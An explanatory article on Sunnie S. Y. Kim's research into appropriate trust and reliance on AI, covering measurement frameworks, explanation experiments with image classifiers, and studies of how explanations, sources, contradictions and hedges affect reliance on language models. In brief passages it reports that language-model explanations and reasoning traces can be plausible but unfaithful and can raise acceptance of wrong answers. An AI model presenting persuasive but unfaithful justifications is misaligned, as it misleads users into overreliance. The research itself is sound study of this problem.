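# Sunnie S. Y. Kim on appropriate trust and reliance in AI

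## Kim's research agenda and what she means by appropriate reliance

Sunnie S. Y. Kim researches human-AI interaction, the study of how people use AI systems and what they do with the results. She argues that people should rely on an AI system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Designers should therefore aim for appropriate trust, which may be less than they could win from users.

Kim studied statistics and data science at Yale and earned her doctorate in computer science at Princeton in 2025, advised by the computer-vision researcher Olga Russakovsky. She then worked as a senior research scientist at Apple. According to Microsoft Research's profile of her, she is now a senior researcher at its New York lab, in the group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, where she interned in 2023. Most of her studies are joint work. Her frequent co-authors include Russakovsky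 and her internship supervisors, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Q. Vera Liao.

Kim's goal has remained appropriate trust and reliance, but her emphasis has shifted to how to tell whether a given explanation or warning helps. Her curriculum vitae lists "Establishing Appropriate Trust in AI through Transparency and Explainability", which she presented in 2024 at the doctoral consortium of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. That title names the goal of appropriate trust, to be reached by telling people about a system and giving them explanations with its outputs. The title of her May 2025 dissertation, *Advancing Responsible AI with Human-Centered Evaluation*, mentions neither trust nor explanation, though one chapter is about fostering appropriate reliance. The difference is probably not a change of mind, because Kim and her colleagues had already found by 2022, in experiments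 with image classifiers, that explanations led people to believe wrong answers as well as right ones.

Kim argues that AI systems have to be tested on people. AI developers mostly evaluate their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Some ask human raters to score outputs for fluency or coherence without telling them what the outputs are for, and some use another AI model instead of a human judge. Kim grants that these methods are cheap and easy to scale, but she says they are unrealistic and often fail to measure what matters to a user. She bases her argument on her experiments on image explanations, interviews with users of a bird-identification app, and experiments with large language models (LLMs), which generate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT.

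### Four cases

In the slides of her talk *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim defines appropriate reliance as relying on accurate AI outputs and not relying on inaccurate ones. Overreliance is relying on an inaccurate output, and underreliance is not relying on an accurate one.

| | The user accepts the output | The user rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
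| **The output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (rightly declining to rely) |

One of Kim's examples of overreliance is the lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief with judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. She also cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. That clause doesn't cover underreliance, which gets less press coverage but also does harm. Microsoft, describing its own research programme on the subject, lists poor joint performance and abandoned products among the consequences of relying on AI too much or too little.

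### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In these definitions, reliance is something a person does, trust is an attitude towards the system, and trustworthiness is a property of the system, roughly how able and dependable it is. Researchers often use the terms interchangeably, and Kim takes care to distinguish them. For trust she draws on two older definitions, one by Roger Mayer and colleagues (1995) about organisations and one by John Lee and Katrina See (2004) about automation. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The vulnerability matters for research because, as Kim notes, if participants in a laboratory have nothing to lose, a questionnaire about trust measures only their confidence. An experimenter who counts how often people follow an AI's advice is measuring reliance, even if the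 paper calls it trust.

People's behaviour does not always match their attitudes. The bird-app users told Kim and her colleagues that they trusted the app, but many still checked its identifications before accepting them. Behaviour is also hard to measure. In her LLM experiments, Kim measures agreement, the share of questions on which a participant's final answer matches the AI's. She acknowledges that this captures reliance only indirectly, since the participant might have reached the same answer alone, but it lets her compare how people behave when they see different versions of an AI response.

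Kim's stated goal for trust is that people's trust in a system should match its actual trustworthiness. This goal concerns the system as a whole, while the four cells concern one output at a time, so a person can meet one standard and miss the other. For example, someone who correctly believes that a system is right four times in five has well-calibrated trust but may still not know which answers to reject.

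Researchers worried about both errors before there were AI assistants. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) traces the concern to studies of automation in the 1980s, in which some people followed plainly wrong advice from machines and others ignored sound information from control systems. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named these errors misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it when it would have helped. Researchers still use both terms. Lee and See later distinguished calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, from resolution, how finely that trust follows differences in what the system can do. A person who trusts a system equally on easy and hard cases can be well calibrated on average but have no resolution.

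### A hundred questions

In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Three users see its answers and accept or reject each one. Because each question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Wrong answers rejected | Final score |
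|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| C | 75 | 5 | 15 | 90 |

User A trusts the system completely and accepts every answer, so A's score equals the system's and all 20 of A's errors are overreliance. User B is much warier and cuts overreliance from 20 cases to 5, but also rejects 20 correct answers and scores lower than A. Judged on overreliance alone, B would be better than A and as good as C, even though C scores 15 points higher than B. A user who rejected every answer would never overrely but would score only 20.

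Accepting the right number of answers is not enough either. User C accepts 80, the same number that the system gets right, but does well because of which answers C rejects. Someone who accepted 80 answers at random would on average accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones and score 68, lower than anyone in the table.

The scores count all errors equally, but some errors are often worse than others. If accepting a wrong answer means taking the wrong medicine, and rejecting a right one means calling the pharmacist, then B is better off than A despite the lower score. Kim acknowledges tradeoffs between overreliance and underreliance, and doubts that one remedy will suit every setting.

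### Judging the outcome or judging the decision

The case of User A also shows a weakness in the definition. Suppose A knows the system is right 80% of the time, but knows nothing about the subject and can't check the answers. A's best strategy is then to accept every answer. Under Kim's definition A still overrelies 20 times, because the definition depends on whether each answer was correct. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that "appropriate reliance" has become an overloaded term for this reason. They propose two replacements: outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones, and strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person's way of deciding was sensible.

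This makes the definition unfair as a way to judge users, but it works much better as a way to compare designs. If fewer people accept a wrong answer when it comes with sources than when it comes without them, the sources have helped, whether or not each person's decision was sensible.

A single combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. Explanations had much the same effect on how often participants followed the advice, whether it was right or wrong. When an AI is right more often than not, people who follow it more will score higher even if they get no better at telling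 good advice from bad. Kim avoids this problem by reporting results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

Other researchers have tried to repair the measure by bringing in what the person would have answered alone. Max Schemmer and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), use a sequence in which people answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again. They then keep two rates:

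- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, which removes the coincidental agreement that troubles Kim's measure. Keeping the rates separate is also useful. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to take more good advice (relative AI reliance) than explanations that only listed features. They also made people less able to resist bad advice than no explanation did, lowering relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6% (95% confidence interval). However, both rates depend on which answers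 turned out right, so they don't help with User A's case.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does address that case. It starts from a contradiction in published results. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests people should have followed it more. But when researchers sort the errors by the usual definition, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests people should have followed it less.

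Their alternative defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final choice, $y^{AI}$ the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's own. Guo and colleagues then calculate the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same question and the same two recommendations and weighs the probabilities correctly. A person overrelies if their level is above the ideal one and underrelies if it is below, so a single answer can no longer count as overreliance.

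The hundred questions can illustrate this too. Suppose a user's own answers match the AI's on 60 questions, 54 of them correctly, and differ on the other 40. Of those 40, 30 are routine, and the AI gets 24 of them right. The other 10 are odd, and the AI gets 2 right. A careful reader could tell the two kinds apart. The AI still scores 80, and the user alone would score 68. An ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the routine questions and the user's own answers on the odd ones, and scores 54 + 24 + 8 = 86. That means following the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 75%.

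User D follows the AI every time and scores 80. D relies on it too much, and Guo and colleagues call the resulting shortfall *reliance loss*. User E follows the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements, which is the right number, but picks 25 routine questions and 5 odd ones, and also scores 80 on average. E's shortfall is all *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of what ideal use of the two sources would add to the score of the better one alone, here 86 − 80 = 6 points. D and E each lose all 6 points, but D may only need better information about how accurate the AI is, while E needs a reason, or some help, to look more closely at each case.

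If routine and odd questions looked the same, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI every time, because the AI is right on 26 of the 40 disagreements. D's policy would then be the appropriate one. The outcome-based definition could not give this result for User A.

Both alternatives require extra data, including each person's own answer before any advice. Kim chose not to collect those answers in her experiment on expressions of uncertainty because she did not expect participants to be able to answer the questions unaided. The framework of Guo and colleagues also needs the ideal odds for every case. It assumes that an explanation is derived from the question and the AI's answer, so an ideal decision-maker learns nothing new from it. That assumption seems right for a heatmap laid over a photograph, but less so for a chatbot's answer with links to sources, which can contain facts that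 were in neither the question nor the answer.

The field has not settled on any of these definitions. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance", "warranted trust" and several other terms, often used interchangeably and often with more than one definition each. One paper in their table defines appropriate *trust* as the fraction of tasks on which people used a model's correct predictions and declined its wrong ones, which is what Kim calls appropriate *reliance*. Mehrotra and colleagues instead consider trust appropriate when what a person believes about the system's trustworthiness is true. The measures also vary. Nearly 40% of the papers compared the system's capabilities with what people reported about their trust, about 26% used behaviour, and nearly 20% used both. Two papers can therefore both report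 a gain in appropriate trust but have measured different things. Kim advises researchers to state which definition they are using and why their measure fits it.

Sorting cases into the four cells also requires a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, covers personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. Kim's own experiments on reliance use only questions whose answers she can check.

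## Why a convincing explanation may not be a useful one

People need a way to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and AI researchers have mostly offered them explanations. Suppose an app identifies the bird in a photo as a cardinal and highlights the part of the photo that counted most towards that answer. A highlight on the bird's red crest gives the user some reason to accept the answer, while a highlight on a branch gives the user a reason to doubt it.

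Explanations can help people catch wrong answers only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones, and people notice the difference. Kim objects that researchers who proposed new explanation methods seldom checked either condition. They usually showed a few examples that looked sensible, reported an automatic score, or asked people whether they liked the explanations. A method could pass all of these tests even if its users accepted every wrong answer.

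Tests on people are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database and could confirm that 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because their search only caught tests in papers with phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. An earlier review they cite found that, of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five tested with users and one in three relied on anecdotal examples alone. Even the papers that involved people often just asked them whether the method was explainable, yes or no.

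### Plausible, faithful, useful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. It is useful if it helps people do something better, such as catch errors.

A plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model it explains. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the example of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture. Its neat outline of a bird in a photo looks like evidence that a classifier was attending to the bird, even though the edge detector doesn't use the classifier. Explanations from language models raise the same worry, since developers train these models to write coherent and helpful text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible and questionably faithful.

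A faithful explanation can also look bad. If a classifier recognises seabirds by the water behind them, a faithful explanation highlights the water, and someone judging by plausibility will blame the explanation for a fault in the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) warns that nobody can tell by looking whether the explanation or the model is at fault. A faithful explanation may also be useless for catching errors, because a classifier can respond to the right part of the bird and still name the wrong species.

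*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) concludes that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue, because people want an explanation to help them understand a decision, not to persuade them of it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, instead counts plausibility as desirable because it makes explanations easier to interpret and accept. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users working in care found technically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples from their own work. People can't use an explanation they can't follow, but making it easier to accept only helps when the AI's answer is right.

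### Testing explanations on people

*HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations; Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods on 950 people recruited online. All four methods explain image classifiers, models that sort photos into classes such as bird species.

Two of the methods produce heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photo that counted most towards an answer. GradCAM makes heatmaps for an existing classifier. BagNet is itself a classifier. It gathers evidence for each class from small regions of the photo, shows that evidence as a heatmap, and picks the class with the most evidence in total.

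ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes, small pieces of training photos that the models learn to use as representations of a class. ProtoPNet compares a new photo with ten prototypes for each species and adds up the similarities. ProtoTree checks the photo for one prototype at a time, and each result determines which prototype it checks next, until it reaches a species.

In the *agreement task*, participants saw ten predictions one at a time, each with its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Five of the ten were right. In the *distinction task*, they saw four explanations of the same photo, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class. Kim and colleagues treat the distinction task as the main test because participants have to compare explanations and can't simply accept the only one shown.

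Participants did not see the names of the classes. If they had, they could have recognised the object in the photo and picked the matching word without using the explanation. Without the names, a comparison group that saw no explanations would have had no basis for choosing an answer, so Kim and colleagues compared the results with guessing instead.

The agreement task gave these results:

| Method and photos | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Gap (points) |
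|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| GradCAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, participants believed about 71% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for whatever claim you are shown. They may well be right, but the experiment can't show that the explanations *caused* the belief. People who assume that image classifiers are usually right would also accept most predictions, with or without a heatmap. The small gap between the two rates is better evidence, because it shows how little the explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

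In the distinction task, participants picked the correct class about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With GradCAM on birds, they were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier's first choice was right, but 26.4% of the time, close to chance, when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class the classifier had chosen, and they answered correctly 69.2% of the time on the photos it got right. So they were probably reading the classifier's preference off the heatmaps, which leads to the correct species only when the classifier is right, whereas a user who wants to catch errors needs help when it is wrong.

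Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. One participant explained that without an explanation there would be no way to question the model when it was wrong. That is a sensible reason, but participants who had explanations believed most of the wrong predictions.

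### Scores and ratings

Automatic scores would not have revealed the problem. One common score, the pointing game, counts a heatmap as a success if its hottest point falls on the object. When the classifier named the wrong bird, the GradCAM heatmap for the wrong species passed 83% of the time, and the heatmap for the true species passed 73% of the time. The score can't distinguish them well because every candidate is a bird, so every heatmap tends to land on the bird. In the agreement task, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores of this kind and participants' confidence in a prediction.

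People's ratings of their own understanding did not reveal it either. After the task, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on average (3 is fair, 4 is good). When they learned how they had done, the average fell to 3.5. The drop was small and came mostly from the agreement task, but several participants said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

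In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence on this point. They showed 200 people line graphs with highlighted regions and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. Because they had built the AI, they could control how faithful the highlights were. With the least faithful highlights, participants predicted correctly 52.5% of the time, little better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully faithful highlights, average accuracy rose to 69%, but the improvement came from the 23 of 51 people who scored 80% or more, while others stayed near chance.

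An explanation can contain too much to be useful. Concept-based explanations explain a prediction by listing named features and their weights, and some methods draw on more than a thousand features. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark which concepts they could see in a photo, then calculated which of four classes the explanation would favour given those marks. With 8 concepts, people found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per photo; with 32, they found 56.8% and took 46 seconds. The favoured class matched the model's prediction about 64% of the time in both cases. People who saw only example photos of each class matched it 60% of the time, in under 12 seconds.

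Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. That exact limit depends heavily on people's stated preferences, since the marking task never went above 32. By Kim's own standards, such preferences are weak evidence. For example, in *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), a small study that Kim co-wrote, the 24 participants preferred explanations with labels that appeared as they moved the cursor over the bird, but did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher than with static explanations.

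### Birds, circuit boards and mazes

HIVE's tasks are artificial, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They also simplified the prototype methods, because people in pilot tests found the full explanations overwhelming. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matches without the similarity scores, and made only the last two of ProtoTree's decisions themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that such models don't work this way, and that people give unreliable answers when asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. These objections are good reasons to be cautious about the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results, but the first doesn't apply to the heatmaps.

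A more serious problem is that HIVE's participants knew little about birds and could not see the classifier's predictions, whereas experts at work know their subject and can see what the AI predicted. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave factory workers at Siemens an AI score for each electronic product they inspected, and gave half of them a heatmap as well. The heatmaps helped workers judge when to trust the AI, as explanations are meant to do. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without, and also followed more of its right ones.

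The same team ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays, and heatmaps again raised overall accuracy. But the radiologists overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw heatmaps, compared with 57.7% when they didn't. Their overall accuracy still rose because they followed the AI more often when it was right.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a theory that could explain such differences. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's proposed path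 on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, which take a lot of work to solve alone, it reduced overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, since following them takes nearly as much work as solving the maze. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. In one version the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This result has limited practical value, because an AI system that could detect its own illegal moves could avoid making them.

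The theory fits the factory well. A heatmap on a circuit board shows where the defect should be, and the workers had a picture of a faultless product for comparison, so they could often check the heatmap at a glance. The theory also fits *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), in which participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones using visual explanations. Those explanations contained the evidence, and people could often work out the correct answer from them alone.

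A heatmap over a bird's wing gives a beginner nothing to compare the wing with. When Kim and colleagues added three example photos of the predicted species to the GradCAM explanation, participants believed 83.2% of correct predictions and 63.2% of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates grew from 5 percentage points to 20, but participants still believed most of the wrong predictions.

Some explanations do help people catch errors, when they give people something they can check and the knowledge to check it. Kim's narrower claim still holds: neither a convincing appearance nor a good rating shows that an explanation will help them do this. In medical imaging, for example, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians generally rate heatmaps well. But in one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 87.7%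 of cases correctly with the AI's prediction alone and 88.5% with a heatmap added. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

People also want explanations for reasons other than catching errors. Developers use them to find bugs, and users of the bird app told Kim and her colleagues that they hoped to learn to identify birds themselves. HIVE tested neither use, so a method that failed there might still be good for teaching or debugging. Plausibility would be a poor guide for debugging too, because a faithful explanation of a broken model should look wrong.

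## What makes people rely on a language model's answers

A language model writes its own explanations, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label, and researchers have to add a method to explain it. If a user asks whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, ChatGPT will typically answer and then add supporting facts, such as the populations of Brazil and South America.

Kim and her colleagues call these supporting facts an explanation because they give the reader reasons to believe the answer. In research on explainable AI, the word usually means an account of how the model reached its output, which heatmaps are supposed to provide. A response can give reasons to believe an answer without showing how the model reached it. For example, Brazil's population is relevant to the question even if the model didn't use it.

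Kim and her colleagues interviewed 16 people after sessions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Some pointed to the step-by-step layout of its maths, others to its citations. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. One of them said ChatGPT was just "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

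Before answering, newer models also generate a reasoning trace, which looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that these traces do not faithfully represent the model's computations. The study's participants found traces and summaries of traces less helpful than explanations written after the answer for understanding how the model had reached it.

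### From ChatGPT to Theta

The 16 interviews were part of a June 2024 study in which each participant used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in 9 of those. They then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step", but changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

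These numbers are too small to generalise from, and Kim and her colleagues used the study mainly to find out what people look for in a response. Participants paid attention to explanations, contradictions and sources. Across both rounds, they got the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those they had checked a source. One participant first accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

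The main experiment followed in August 2024, with 308 people recruited online. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, using responses from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They got explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. Theta was wrong half the time, but participants did not know this and never learned which answers were right. They could open the links in a response but were asked not to search the web themselves.

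Each response came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. This table gives the share of questions that participants answered correctly:

| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Wrong** | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. With an explanation alone, acceptance of right answers rose from 67.2% to 78.2%, and acceptance of wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. Sources alone had the effect a designer would want, raising acceptance of right answers to 73.4% and lowering acceptance of wrong ones to 68.2%. This difference in effect between right and wrong answers was significant.

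When Theta gave only an answer, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because of the questions Kim and her colleagues chose. They kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so that participants would need help. People's hunches on such questions tend to be wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. The comparison between response types is still fair because the researchers assigned them to questions at random, but the percentages may not carry over to easier questions.

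### What people like and what helps them

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation and no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, an explanation raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

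A company that chose between designs by these ratings would always add explanations and would not notice the extra overreliance. Kim and her colleagues suspect that something similar has already happened in training. Developers tune language models on people's preferences, people prefer longer and more detailed answers, and the models' answers now include explanations that users didn't ask for. The researchers warn that the qualities that make an explanation clear and compelling may also cause overreliance.

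The conflict persists with newer models. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in a plain sequence of steps. They also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often in the formats they preferred.

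One way to reduce overreliance is to have the model give arguments against its answer as well as for it. Palod and colleagues tested this on hard science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam, with participants who knew the basics but could not easily solve the problems. Participants shown only the AI's answer accepted 61% of right answers and about 53% of wrong ones. They accepted 75% and about 58% with a one-sided explanation, and 68% and about 47% with arguments on both sides, so only the two-sided version clearly reduced overreliance.

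Reasoning traces did better than you would expect from the paper's warnings about them. People who saw them accepted 76% of right answers and about 55% of wrong ones, so their overall accuracy was the same as that of people who saw two-sided explanations. Only 25 people saw each version, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Links that few people open

Theta's sources helped, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one in four chances. Another 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people are more likely to open sources. Participants who opened a source still accepted most of the wrong answers.

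Some participants judged a response by whether it had any sources. In written comments, 29 people said they went against Theta's answer because it gave none. That rule works only if sources accompany good answers and not bad ones. Kim and her colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate links, and warn that broken or fabricated ones could make overreliance worse.

Two large experiments suggest that citations can raise people's trust in AI answers even when the citations are invalid or random. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to 4,927 Americans and found that reference links raised trust by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations raised trust, although trust was lower among people who checked them. Both results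 are based on the trust people reported, so they don't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted.

People's accounts of their own checking are also doubtful. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, 94.7% said they verified responses sometimes, but not always. However, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how people used several chatbots and found that the rates of hovering over and clicking on references were both below 25% on every system, though user satisfaction stayed high.

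Making sources easier to check may help more than adding more of them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a chatbot's claim about data. People rated wrong claims as less accurate when given these citations than when given the underlying code, probably because the window was easier to read. This fits the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking much easier.

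### Sources alone, or sources with an explanation?

In the table of results, adding sources helped whether Theta was right or wrong, both with an explanation and without one. The best two designs are therefore sources only, which did best when Theta was wrong, and sources with an explanation, which did best when it was right. Kim and her colleagues point out that the better choice depends on how accurate the model is. They don't calculate the accuracy at which the two designs would do equally well, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

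If a model is right with probability $p$, and users score $r$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong, their expected accuracy is

$$p\,r + (1-p)\,w$$

For sources only, $r$ is 73.4% and $w$ is 31.8%. For both together, $r$ is 79.9% and $w$ is 23.1%. The two designs tie when $p$ is about 57%.

| Model's accuracy | Users with sources only | Users with both | Users who accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
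| 50% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 65.1% | 68.5% | 80% |
| 95% | 71.3% | 77.1% | 95% |

Current chatbots are right far more than 57% of the time on most factual questions, which favours giving both. If people asked a 95% accurate model 1,000 questions, removing the explanations would prevent about 4 cases of overreliance but cause about 62 cases of underreliance. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is possible for drug doses but unlikely for trivia.

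The calculation assumes that people would accept and reject answers at the same rates whatever the model's accuracy, which the experiment did not test. The last column of the table is a reason to doubt this assumption. People who used a 95% accurate model for a while would probably notice how good it was and stop rejecting a fifth of its right answers. They might also stop checking, and then catch even fewer of its mistakes.

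### When an explanation contradicts itself

One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The explanation put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes the share about half. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, 3 contained a contradiction like this. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

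Kim and her colleagues had not planned these contradictions in ChatGPT's responses, so the difference might have come from the three questions involved. A later experiment makes that unlikely. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to 604 people and deliberately varied whether each response was consistent. Participants agreed with 85.2% of the consistent responses and 62.3% of the inconsistent ones.

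Kim's team suggests software to find and highlight contradictions. Its benefit depends on how often contradictions occur in wrong answers and how rarely they occur in right ones. In the 2024 material, none of the right answers contained contradictions, so a highlight would have reliably indicated a wrong answer, but 9 of the 12 wrong answers would have had no highlight.

The 604 participants also took part in a test of whether general messages about language models change how people use them. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues, had reported an earlier experiment with 470 people, which showed that a video of under five minutes can change beliefs. People who watched a video presenting the models as companions credited them with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than people who watched a video presenting them as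 machines or tools, or no video. In the later experiment, Chen and colleagues found that reliance was harder to change, with agreement staying between 74% and 77% whichever video people had seen. The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video were less willing than others to accept self-contradictory responses.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A language model can also express uncertainty in the answer itself. Kim tested this with Liao, Vaughan, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Stephanie Ballard in an experiment published in 2024. The 404 participants answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use any resources they liked, including web searches. Most also saw responses adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal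 hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

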